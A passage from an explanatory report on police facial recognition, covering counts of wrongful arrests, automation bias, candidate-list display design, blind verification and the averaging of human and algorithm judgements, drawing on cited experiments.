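| ACLU | July 2026 | 15 | Arrests after an incorrect face match |

The ACLU's total rose from 14 to 15 when reporters revealed the case of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office had wrongly arrested over a car theft. Dillon was already on the April list, though some news reports describe him as the fifteenth person. Vernau is not on the list, presumably because the software identified him correctly. Adding Vernau and the plaintiff in the Kentucky case would bring the total to at least 17.

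The smaller figure of nine is also consistent with the other counts. Yu and Wessler counted at least seven arrests that followed a tainted line-up, and Richardson's case makes eight. Argueta and colleagues appear to reach nine by adding the case of Alonzo Sawyer, whose probation officer wrongly confirmed the match and later retracted the statement.

All these totals are minimums. Gatlin's arrest took more than three years to become public and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five, so more recent cases will probably emerge. Williams's 2021 arrest already raises the count of ten to eleven. Many people may never learn that a face search led to their arrest. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified". An earlier Post investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal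 investigations that used the technology and found that police rarely told defendants. An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner would probably never appear on any list.

The rate of wrongful arrests per search is even harder to estimate, because the number of searches is also unknown. Most US departments do not have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it. Clearview AI, a maker of the software, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its product. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that 27 percent of US jurisdictions used face recognition in 2024, with a plausible range of 20 to 41 percent, but a jurisdiction could run one search a year or thousands. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by a guess at the number of searches would therefore give a poor estimate of the risk.

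A more useful figure would be the share of people arrested after a match who were innocent. A police force could calculate a minimum by recording every search that led to an arrest and how the case ended, although the count would miss some innocent people.

### Crimes that searches help to solve

Police argue that a list of mistakes leaves out the crimes that face recognition solves. Investigators used it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. They also collected phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, so the case supports using face recognition to find suspects but provides little evidence about arresting people on a match alone.

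A search can also help clear someone by pointing to a different suspect. When Fargo police finally submitted the bank's surveillance photographs, other people came to their attention, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. If police had submitted the photographs at the start, the search might have spared Lipps her arrest. These benefits are as hard to measure as the harm, because counting either requires the same missing records.

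### Automation bias or ordinary shortcuts

Campaigners often blame the arrests on automation bias. Timilehin Ojo argues in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that once the software returns a face, officers look for evidence that confirms the match rather than evidence against it. The report of a "100% match" fits this explanation. So does the case of Nijeer Parks. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested him for robbery in 2019 even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Without the face match, officers would probably have followed the physical evidence.

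Other cases are harder to explain this way. Vernau's arrest did not depend on a wrong answer from the software. Some of the detectives who sought Kimberlee Williams may not have known that software was involved. The lead detective in the St Louis case agreed in court that the steps he took were not a reliable way to identify someone. Fargo's police chief said he had found no malice in the Lipps case, only perhaps "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

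Merino and colleagues put more weight on such failures. They argue that police in these cases often skipped traditional steps, such as checking alibis, and that critics who blame the software misunderstand its role, which is to support ordinary investigation. Mistaken identifications were common before face recognition. The National Registry of Exonerations lists 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total.

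The known cases cannot show how much each explanation contributes. A detective who fails to check an alibi may be short of time, or may think the match has made the check unnecessary, and the case file will look the same either way. Wrongful arrests also give a biased picture of how police use matches, because they leave out cases where a detective checked an alibi and dropped the lead. To separate the explanations, researchers could give detectives identical case files, tell some that the suspect's name came from a face search and others that it came from an informant, and compare how many checks each group makes.

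The two explanations can reinforce each other. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that a detective may trust a match reported by a colleague as readily as one reported by the software. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's search system relies on local officers to investigate, and Fargo's chief pointed to the prosecutor and the judge. If each person expects someone else to catch the error, an innocent person can be jailed even when nobody trusts the software completely.

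Ordinary investigative shortcuts also become more dangerous when a suspect comes from a face search, because nothing else may connect that person to the crime. If the detective skips the alibi check and relies on a visual comparison or a line-up, the only evidence is still that the suspect looks like the perpetrator.

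## What the screen should show

Most of the known wrongful arrests began when someone chose a face on a screen. An agency can change what that person sees by altering the software's settings, which is usually easier than finding more skilled reviewers. But every change has a drawback, because information that misleads a reviewer about one candidate may help with another.

Gibb and Riemen, drawing on the experience of the Dutch national police, report that buyers and sellers of fingerprint systems often overlook the monitor, even though an ordinary office display may not show fine ridge detail well enough for a comparison.

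### A score, a verdict or neither

Mueller and colleagues compared two ways of showing the software's answer. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people. For each pair, they first answered alone on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the software's output and answered again. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score and knew the threshold for a match. In the next, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told everyone that the software had been more than 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests, and it made no mistakes on these pairs.

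Showing people scores improved their sensitivity (d′) by about as much as showing them only verdicts, and nobody in either group got every pair right, which they would have done by copying the software. But people who saw only verdicts leaned further towards "same". A verdict also changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the underlying score was close to the threshold or far from it. People who saw scores changed their answers more when the score was far from the threshold (correlations of 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for different-person pairs). The verdict group was therefore overconfident about the pairs for which the software's result was least certain.

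The verdict group leaned more towards "same" than the score group even before they saw the software's output for each pair. This difference appeared within the first 40 pairs, so people may have come to expect a match after seeing a run of "match" verdicts. But a third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs without software, leaned towards "same" about as much as the verdict group. The verdicts may therefore have done little harm, while the scores reduced a bias that people develop anyway when nearly every pair matches.

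Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score, which makes sense at a passport gate. But they did not randomly assign people to the two formats, and because the software made no mistakes, the experiment could not measure how often people accept a wrong match. In a search of millions of photographs, the wrong candidates are on the list because they scored highly. A high score beside a close non-match could make the reviewer more confident when they should be cautious. Even random scores can make a face look more similar to the probe.

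Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, found no benefit from showing scores. In a pilot study at the University of Glasgow, two groups of about 16 students judged 40 pairs of faces, one group with a dissimilarity score (higher means less alike) and one without. Students who saw scores correctly judged 60 percent of different-person pairs and 65 percent of same-person pairs, compared with 68 percent of both for students who did not. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Ng does report significantly lower sensitivity with scores, but the analysis seems to count each of the 32 students twice. The software was also poor. Given one same-person pair and one different-person pair, it would have given the different-person pair the higher score only 74 percent of the time.

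In a larger experiment, 36 people saw a "same" or "different" label beside each pair, with a dissimilarity score for half the pairs. They rated their trust in each label from 0 to 100. Ng analysed only the same-person pairs, some of which were wrongly labelled "different".

| Label | Accuracy with scores | Accuracy without scores | Trust with scores | Trust without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("same") | 84.8% | 85.1% | 67.4 | 70.1 |
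| Wrong ("different") | 55.2% | 57.0% | 45.8 | 45.6 |

People trusted the wrong labels less, but the scores did not help them do so. The scores were unlikely to help, because Ng put the wrong labels on the same-person pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the score tended to support the wrong label. The results also do not cover false matches, because every wrong label Ng analysed was a missed match.

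A score can help a reviewer decide how much to rely on the software only if the software's wrong answers score differently from its correct ones. An agency can check this by comparing the scores of right and wrong candidates in past searches where it knows the answer. If wrong candidates score nearly as highly as right ones, the score is of little use as a warning.

Hiding both the score and the verdict prevents them from influencing the reviewer, but also from helping. That help would be especially useful with poor images, because software can still be accurate when an untrained person is only guessing. A reviewer who cannot judge such an image should not be the only source of an answer.

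### Shuffling and shortening the list

Fingerprint examiners accept too many wrong candidates at the top of a list and miss too many right ones near the bottom. One proposed remedy is to remove the scores and shuffle the candidates so that their position doesn't reveal their rank. Dutch police already hide candidates' names from examiners, and Gibb and Riemen write that the force is considering this step too. They say it needs more research, and it has no measured benefit yet. Shuffling also doesn't make similar candidates easier to tell apart. The Australian passport study shuffled its lists of eight faces, and people still got about half of the lists wrong.

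Shuffling the candidates may add less time than it seems. In the earlier example of 100 fingerprint searches with 15 candidates each, 20 lists included the true match, and 19 of those had it in first place. Suppose an examiner works down each list and stops on finding a match. The 80 lists without a match take 1,200 comparisons in any order. The other 20 take about 28 comparisons if ranked and 160 if shuffled. Shuffling therefore adds about 11 percent to the total, because most of the comparisons are on lists without a match.

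The larger drawback of hiding the ranking is that an examiner who gets tired or runs out of time may never reach the true match, which the ranking would usually have put first. Rank is also evidence, even though examiners tend to overuse it. An agency could keep most of the ranking's value by revealing the original order after the examiner has compared every candidate, and asking for a second look if the examiner rejected the top-ranked candidate.

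Shortening the list has better experimental support. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that, besides causing the extra errors already described, lists of 100 faces made both experienced and inexperienced reviewers less confident and slower to answer. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When reviewers failed to find the person, they seemed to start guessing, often wrongly.

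But a shorter list may leave out the culprit. In the earlier test with a heavily blurred photograph, even the two algorithms that succeeded ranked the right person below tenth, so a list of ten would have missed them. Suppose reviewers find the culprit on 70 percent of the short lists that include them and 60 percent of the long ones. Reviewers would then find more culprits with the longer list only if it were at least 17 percent more likely to include them (70 divided by 60 is about 1.17). That is plausible for a blurred image but not for a clear portrait, where the best software nearly always puts the right person near the top. The length of the list should therefore depend on image quality. A screen could show ten candidates first and offer more only after the reviewer has recorded a decision on each, which might also discourage guessing.

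### A way to reject everyone

The screen needs a "none of these" button because the culprit may not be on the list. But the button does not prevent false identifications. Stewart and Kukucka offered it in both of their simulated searches, where every candidate was innocent, and 74 percent of people in one search and 57 percent in the other still chose someone.

Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, found much the same. In this experiment, 541 students compared a still from a crime video with either one photograph or six, and could always answer that nobody matched. When the culprit was absent, they wrongly accepted the single photograph 20 percent of the time, but picked someone from the six 59 percent of the time. When the culprit was present, they chose correctly 83 percent of the time with one photograph and 65 percent with six.

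Stewart and Kukucka suggest two additions from research on eyewitnesses. The first is a reminder that the culprit may not be on the list. An agency could make this more specific by telling reviewers what share of its past lists included the right person. If the share is one in five, reviewers have a reason to expect "none of these" to be the usual answer, but they will probably also reject more true matches.

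A second option is to show candidates one at a time. A reviewer who sees all the faces together may pick the one most like the probe, even if it is not a good match. When the faces appear singly, the reviewer has to judge whether each one resembles the probe closely enough to accept.

But researchers who study eyewitnesses disagree about the underlying psychology. Yuen describes a rival theory that seeing several faces together helps people notice and ignore the features the faces share. This could matter for a candidate list, because the software chose every face for its likeness to the probe. If all ten men have the thief's heavy eyebrows, the eyebrows are no reason to choose one over another.

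Yuen's results give this theory little support, since people told culprits from innocent suspects better with one photograph than with six. They also show a problem with viewing candidates separately, because each face is a new chance to make a mistake. If reviewers wrongly accepted 20 percent of innocent faces, a list of six innocent people would produce an average of 1.2 wrong acceptances. When the students saw six faces together and could pick only one, the average was 0.59. Reviewers would probably be stricter if they knew that at most one candidate could be right, so the real figure for separate viewing may be lower. An agency that adopts separate viewing should still count how many candidates its reviewers accept per list.

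A compromise is to show the candidates together but ask for a judgement on each. After the students chose from the six photographs, Yuen asked them how sure they were that each of the others was not the culprit. Combining these ratings with the students' choices made it easier to separate guilty suspects from innocent ones, although showing a single photograph still worked slightly better. Asking the same question about a candidate list would require the reviewer to look at the twelfth face as well as the first.

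### Adding people who cannot be guilty

In an ordinary police line-up, a witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, has made an obvious mistake. A candidate list has no fillers, so any choice can look like a lead. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of a line-up without fillers as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". They suggest adding similar-looking people to the list who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened.

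Adding known innocents to each candidate list would let an agency estimate an error rate it might otherwise never learn. Suppose each list has ten real candidates and ten known innocents who look equally like the probe. Over 1,000 searches, reviewers pick a known innocent 40 times and a real candidate 200 times. If reviewers who make a mistake are equally likely to choose either kind of face, about 40 of the 200 real candidates they picked are also wrong matches, or one in five.

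The most detailed test of adding known innocent people to a comparison used fingerprints. In the first of two experiments in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), 347 students compared a latent print either with a suspect's print alone or with the suspect's print and three fillers, which were similar but non-matching prints from other people. Students who chose a filler learned immediately that they were wrong.

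| Answer | Suspect's print only | Suspect's print and three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect chosen, same finger | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Suspect chosen, different finger | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Filler chosen, suspect's print was the same finger | n/a | 40.8% |
| Filler chosen, suspect's print was a different finger | n/a | 60.1% |
| "No match", same finger | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| "No match", different finger | 64.3% | 26.7% |

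The fillers protected innocent suspects by drawing wrong choices away from them. A match to the suspect became stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of guilt by about 2.9 instead of 1.9. But students missed many more true matches, and "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence. Despite the feedback, students were more overconfident with fillers than without, perhaps because the task was harder, although the two groups also received slightly different instructions for rating their confidence. A second experiment, with forensic science students, also found greater overconfidence with fillers.

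Known innocents protect a suspect only if they look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. In Yuen's experiment, students' choices clustered on about three of the six faces. Yuen estimated that an innocent suspect would therefore be chosen 23 percent of the time, slightly more often than with a single photograph. If all six faces had been equally likely to be chosen, the risk would have been about 10 percent, half the rate with a single photograph.

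Finding good fillers is harder after a database search, because the real candidates are the closest look-alikes among millions of people. A few thousand photographs of people who have died will rarely include anyone as similar. Choosing fillers with the same similarity scores may not help, because Mueller and colleagues found that people and software often disagree about how alike two faces are. An agency would need to test its lists on people and check that their wrong choices are spread evenly across each list.

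### Heat maps and written reasons

Some developers want the software to explain its answer. One method covers part of a face, such as the eyes, and measures how much the similarity score changes. Repeating this for each part produces a heat map of the areas that raised or lowered the score. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes such maps with accompanying text. In one example, the map marked the eyes as different and the rest of the face as similar. The researchers warn that altering one part can change how the whole face appears, so a map may make the software's judgement seem to depend more on individual parts than it does.

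Newer systems use models that handle both images and text. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) is about models that give a similarity score with a written justification. The justification may be easier to read than a map, but it can sound convincing even when the match is wrong.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. If the software proposes the wrong man because his jaw and eyebrows resemble the thief's, a map highlighting those features correctly shows why he was chosen, but it also directs the reviewer to the resemblance that caused the mistake. Pointing out the largest differences between the two faces would give the reviewer something to check that might rule him out.

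Experiments on other tasks give reason for caution about explanations. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, separate verdicts with written explanations made people accept more of the system's answers, both right and wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations had a similar effect with chatbots. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the chatbot gave sources they could check. For a face match, the closest equivalent to a source is the original image, enlarged at the point the explanation mentions.

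These results may not carry over to trained face examiners. Even so, before an agency treats a heat map as a safeguard, it should test whether its own reviewers reject more wrong matches with the map than without it.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A screen can also hold back the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, in which people had to wait for the AI system's advice or ask for it. Participants made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but people tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

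Reviewers who answer first can still be misled by bad advice. In the experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, people answered first but abandoned many correct answers when a poor machine gave bad advice about hard pairs. The first answer may not be fully independent either, since the verdict group in the London experiment leaned towards "same" before seeing the software's answer to each new pair. Committing to an answer could also make people reluctant to change it. Everyone in that experiment answered first, and they often overruled software that was always right.

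The design also leaves a useful record. Stewart and Kukucka propose that reviewers record a decision before seeing the score, then document any change. An agency could use test searches with known answers to count how often seeing the score leads reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it leads them to make one. On a candidate list, however, the reviewer's first decision still depends on the software, because the software chose the faces.

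The table compares the display choices. Where the evidence comes from another task, the effects on candidate lists are predictions.

| Display choice | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold instead of a verdict alone | Less leaning towards "same", but high scores may make look-alikes more convincing | Little difference in overall accuracy | Moderate for single pairs, weak for candidate lists |
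| Shuffled list without scores | Should reduce wrong choices at the top | Should reduce misses lower down, but loses the software's help with poor images | Strong that rank sways examiners, weak that shuffling solves the problem |
| Shorter list | Fewer false identifications | Reviewers find more of the culprits shown, but some culprits drop off the list | Moderate, from tests on candidate lists |
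| "None of these" button and a warning | Probably lower, but many wrong choices remain | May rise | Mostly borrowed from eyewitness research |
| One candidate at a time | Unclear, because each face is another chance of error | Possibly lower | Mostly borrowed from eyewitness research |
| Known-innocent faces | Fewer innocent suspects chosen if the fillers are good, and some errors become visible | Much higher | Moderate for faces and fingerprints, but from students and small line-ups |
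| Heat maps and written reasons | May rise | May fall | Weak, mostly from other tasks |
| Reviewer answers first | Probably lower | May rise | Moderate for other tasks, weak for candidate lists |

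## Who should judge, in what order, and how judgements are combined

Even if the screen hides the similarity score, the analyst may already have heard from a detective that one candidate has two convictions for theft. An agency therefore also needs rules about who compares the images and what they know when they do. Researchers have also tested averaging several separate judgements so that no single person or machine decides alone.

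### Images first, case facts later

Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E), which Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed in 2021, is probably the most prominent rule about the order in which examiners should see information. It sorts information by biasing power (how strongly it might push an examiner towards a conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and relevance (how much the task depends on it). Examiners start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, and never receive information that has no bearing on the comparison.

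Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a worksheet in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. They rated common kinds of information from 1 to 5, with lower numbers for information that is safer to see early.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
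| AFIS rankings and other output | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Suspect's background, such as criminal history | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on published experiments, and a laboratory could reasonably choose different numbers. But the ratings give a clear order for a face search.

In the phone theft, the analyst would first look at the blurred frame alone and write down what it shows before opening the candidate list. The notes might say that the jaw and left ear are visible, that a cap hides the hairline, and that a dark spot on the cheek could be a mole or a shadow. If the frame is too poor to compare, the analyst stops there. Taking notes first guards against the mistake in the Mayfield case, where examiners thought they saw details from Mayfield's clear print in the murky one. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025),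 the FBI laboratory emphasised this linear order more partly because of that case.

The analyst then sees the candidates' photographs without names, scores or ranks, compares each one with the probe, and records a conclusion and a level of confidence. An entry might read "candidate 3, probably the same man, 60 percent sure". The analyst sees the scores only after recording this entry. The analyst may then change the conclusion, but the first answer stays on file with the reason for the change. If the analyst's confidence in candidate 3 rises to 90 percent and the analyst has recorded no new detail in the images, a supervisor can see that the score probably caused the change.

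The analyst should see case facts last, and some of them never. The age of a candidate's photograph matters to the comparison because faces change, but the candidate's convictions are irrelevant to it and should go only to the detective. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that the method works best if a case manager filters the information before it reaches the examiner. In a small police department, the detective on the case may also run the search and would already know the facts, so the department would need to send the comparison to another officer or agency.

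### Whether the order improves the answer

The evidence for LSU-E comes mainly from experiments in which irrelevant information swayed examiners. These experiments make it sensible to withhold such information, but they are only indirect evidence that examiners make fewer mistakes when they receive information in the recommended order.

The order of information made no difference in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, a study of deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants judged the manner of death, for example suicide or homicide, and relied more on background information than on the autopsy findings, whichever they saw first. Those who saw the autopsy findings first reached an initial conclusion, then changed it to fit the background information.

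This result does not transfer directly to faces. An autopsy often cannot show who fired a gun, so the background of the case may deserve more weight than the autopsy, whereas two photographs contain most of what anyone needs to compare them. But people in the face-matching experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also abandoned correct first answers after seeing bad advice. An agency should therefore withhold irrelevant facts completely, because analysts who see them later may still change their final answers. Delaying relevant but biasing facts, such as the score, may help mainly by leaving a record of what the analyst thought without them.

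### A second examiner who does not know the first answer

In *blind verification*, a second analyst checks the first analyst's work without knowing the conclusion, which they would know in ordinary verification. In a face search, hiding the first analyst's notes may not be enough, because a second analyst who receives a single pair of photographs can guess that a colleague picked that face. The second analyst should receive the whole candidate list in a new order, and should also check some lists from which the first analyst chose nobody.

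The most direct evidence that knowing the first examiner's conclusion influences the second examiner comes from firearms laboratories, where examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a study of real casework, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. For example, if examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed with it in 2 percent of cases, those who did not know it would disagree in about 9 percent. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

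Nobody knew the right answers in those cases, so the study cannot show how many of the extra disagreements caught a mistake. Still, a check that almost never produces disagreement is unlikely to catch many mistakes. A prominent firearms examiner testified in 2023 that he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first in more than 50 years of practice, according to Scientific American. Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective", because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently.

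Fingerprint research gives better evidence about accuracy because the researchers knew which prints matched. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) used examiners' independent answers to the same pairs of prints to estimate which errors blind verification could catch. It estimated that a second examiner would have disagreed with 81 percent of false exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly decides that two matching prints came from different sources. Some of those second answers would have been "inconclusive", but even these would prompt another look at a match the laboratory would otherwise have missed.

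The researchers also gave 72 examiners some of the same pairs again about seven months later, without telling them. Examiners repeated about 90 percent of their identifications and exclusions, but only 30 percent of their false exclusions. Many of the false exclusions were therefore lapses or borderline decisions that the same examiner might not repeat. Examiners were less consistent on comparisons they had rated difficult, so a laboratory that cannot check every exclusion could start with the difficult ones.

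A colleague's opinion can also affect face comparisons. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, 195 people watched short videos of a man in a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed the same man. Before most of the photographs, they read a made-up decision of match or non-match, attributed to a *super-recogniser*, someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. The percentages below come from the published average scores.

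| Super-recogniser's supposed opinion | Correct when it was the same man | Correct when it was a different man |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| "Match" | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| "No match" | 75.5% | 83.4% |

Only a "no match" opinion had a statistically clear effect compared with no opinion. When it was wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Agencies that verify only matches may therefore overlook second reviewers who accept a colleague's rejection too readily, a common source of missed culprits.

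Participants who scored higher on a standard face memory test were no less susceptible to bias. But scores on this test did not predict accuracy in the experiment, and only one participant reached the usual level for a super-recogniser, so the result is weak evidence about whether exceptional ability protects people.

### What a second opinion costs

Blind verification reduces false identifications, but requiring both reviewers to accept a lead loses more true matches. Suppose each reviewer accepts 67 percent of culprits and 21 percent of close look-alikes, the rates for untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both will accept about 45 percent of culprits and 4 percent of look-alikes.

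A third blind reviewer could settle the cases where the first two disagree, and would review only those. With a majority rule and the same assumptions, the three would accept about 75 percent of culprits and 11 percent of look-alikes, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts.

Real reviewers will do somewhat worse than this, because some look-alikes fool nearly everyone. Suppose half the look-alikes each fool 38 percent of reviewers and the other half each fool 4 percent. The average is still 21 percent, but two reviewers will both accept about 7 percent of look-alikes instead of 4 percent.

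### Averaging people and machines

A majority vote counts a hesitant "same" and a certain "same" equally, but fusion can take confidence into account. Each person rates how sure they are, the software produces a score, and a fixed rule such as averaging combines the ratings and the score. The people do not see the software's score, so it cannot influence their ratings, and they cannot overrule the combined result.

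Studies of fusion usually measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a reviewer or machine rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like sensitivity (d′), the AUC measures how well the reviewer or machine tells the two kinds of pair apart, regardless of where they draw the line between "same" and "different".

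In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people on 20 very difficult pairs of faces, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. Forensic face examiners compare faces slowly and may testify in court, while face reviewers make quicker comparisons to generate leads.

| Group | People | Median AUC |
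|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The researchers ran four algorithms on the same test. The oldest, from 2015, had an AUC of 0.68, and the best, from 2017, had an AUC of 0.96. When the researchers averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median AUC was 1.0, meaning no errors in ranking the pairs. This combination was more accurate than two examiners together. Averaging the ratings of four examiners also produced a median of 1.0. Ten students together reached only 0.88, below a typical examiner working alone.

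The test showed that people and machines could complement each other, but it is now mainly of historical interest because algorithms have improved greatly since 2017. It also used only 20 pairs, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change a score noticeably. Some individual combinations did worse than the better partner alone, so the test left open when combining judgements helps in practice.

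### When averaging helps

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tried to predict which combinations would work. The team, from NIST and the University of Texas at Dallas, reused 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces from an earlier study. Half the pairs showed the same person. The raters were 27 forensic face examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a meeting on face identification but had no training in it. Each person had 30 seconds to rate a pair from 1 (sure it is the same person) to 5 (sure it is different people).

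The software measured the distance between the two faces' templates, so a higher number meant less alike. Before averaging, the researchers had to put this distance on the same scale as the ratings:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the distance for one pair, s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings.

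Suppose the distances in a test run from 20 to 100 and one pair has a distance of 50. The rescaled score is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20) × (5 − 1) + 1 = 2.5, which is slightly towards "same". If a reviewer rates the pair 4, the fused score is (2.5 + 4) / 2 = 3.25, which is slightly towards "different". The fused score falls on the reviewer's side because the reviewer's rating was further from the middle of the scale than the software's score.

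The AUC depends only on how the fused scores rank the pairs, so the study did not need to decide which scores count as a match. A police force would need to decide that and to fix the ends of the scale in advance. If one odd photograph in the test had produced a distance of 180, the same pair's rescaled score would fall to 1.75 and its fused score to 2.875. The pair would now lean towards "same", although neither the two faces nor the reviewer's opinion had changed.

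The main finding, which the researchers call the proximal accuracy rule, was that averaging helps when the partners are similar in accuracy. Across all possible pairs of people, the benefit fell as the gap between their AUCs grew (a correlation of −0.74). The relationship was stronger for people paired with the machine (−0.90).

The machine's AUC was 0.947. Averaging its judgements with a person's generally improved accuracy if the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 lower, so even someone who scored 0.855 alone could help. Most people in the test were less accurate than the machine. In experiments where people make the final decision, less accurate reviewers often lower accuracy below the machine's, whereas averaging can use their judgements without letting them overrule the machine.

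Signal detection theory helps explain why there is a limit. Let d₁ be the sensitivity of the better partner and d₂ that of the weaker one. If their errors are independent and their scores are equally spread out, the average has this sensitivity:

fused d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

This is higher than d₁ only if d₂ is more than about 41 percent of d₁. For a machine with an AUC of 0.947, the person would need an AUC of at least 0.75, a gap of about 0.20. The real limit was less than half that, perhaps because people and the machine found some of the same pairs difficult. The limit also depends on giving both partners equal weight. In the same idealised model, a rule that weighted each partner by their sensitivity would gain a little even from a weak partner, but the agency would need to know how good each reviewer was.

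### Using only the partners who help

The researchers then compared two ways of combining the group's ratings with the machine's scores. Under the generic scheme, they averaged each person's ratings with the machine's scores. Under the selective scheme, they did this only for people whose AUC was within 0.092 of the machine's, and used the machine's answer alone for everyone else.

| Scheme | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
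|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Selective averaging | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Selective averaging raised mean accuracy only slightly, from 0.962 to 0.969. It helped more by avoiding bad combinations, since 18 of the 73 people made the machine less accurate when the researchers averaged every person's judgements with the machine's. Its minimum of 0.947 follows largely from its design, because the machine's judgements replace those of anyone whose accuracy is too far below the machine's. Carefully chosen pairs of people did about as well without a machine.

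Selection seemed more important among the 184 people in the 2018 test. The machine alone scored 0.958. Averaging everyone's judgements with the machine's lowered the mean to 0.944, while selective averaging raised it to 0.975. The limit on this test was 0.188, about twice the 0.092 on the other test, so an agency cannot simply adopt 0.092 as a rule.

### What the fusion studies leave open

The 2025 study's main result used an algorithm from 2015, which scored 0.947 on those 84 pairs but only 0.68 on the harder 2018 test. Whether a person's accuracy is close enough to the algorithm's for averaging to help therefore depends on the images as well as on the person and the software. Current algorithms make almost no mistakes on clear portraits, so averaging can add little there. It may help more with poor surveillance images, but neither test used them.

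The researchers also chose each limit because it gave the best result on a dataset, then reported the selective scheme's performance on that same dataset, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. A fairer test would set the limit using one group of people and images and try it on another.

Nobody made a live decision with a fused score, and reviewers may behave differently if they know their ratings will be averaged. For example, a reviewer who expects the software's score to favour "same" might answer 5 instead of 4 to make sure the combined result is "different".

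Averaging the software's scores with the reviewer's ratings poses a more basic problem for candidate lists, because in a database search the software has already picked the candidates for their high scores. Using the same scores again would pull every candidate towards "same" and count the resemblance twice. In both tests, by contrast, other people had chosen the pairs that the software scored. An agency could use a different algorithm for the second score, but it would first have to check that the two algorithms do not make the same mistakes.

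It is also unclear who would answer for an averaged verdict. Suppose an examiner rates a pair 4, leaning towards "different", but the fused score leans towards "same". The examiner cannot honestly present the match as their own opinion, and nobody can question the software about its score. Under the selective scheme, some reviewers would have no influence on the result, although an outsider might assume that a person had checked the match. A police force that tried fusion could reduce this problem by reporting both judgements alongside the average and naming the person who decided to act on it.

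Discussion is an alternative to averaging. Phillips and colleagues cite studies in which having two people discuss a pair of faces improved accuracy about as much as averaging two people's separate ratings. Discussion also produces reasons that someone can examine later. Each person should record an answer before they talk, to keep the opinions independent.

### Choosing reviewers by ability

All these methods work better with skilled reviewers, and job titles are only a rough guide to skill. In the 2018 test, 53 percent of forensic face examiners, 46 percent of super-recognisers and 36 percent of face reviewers scored above the estimated 95th percentile for students. But at least one person in each of these groups did worse than the typical student.

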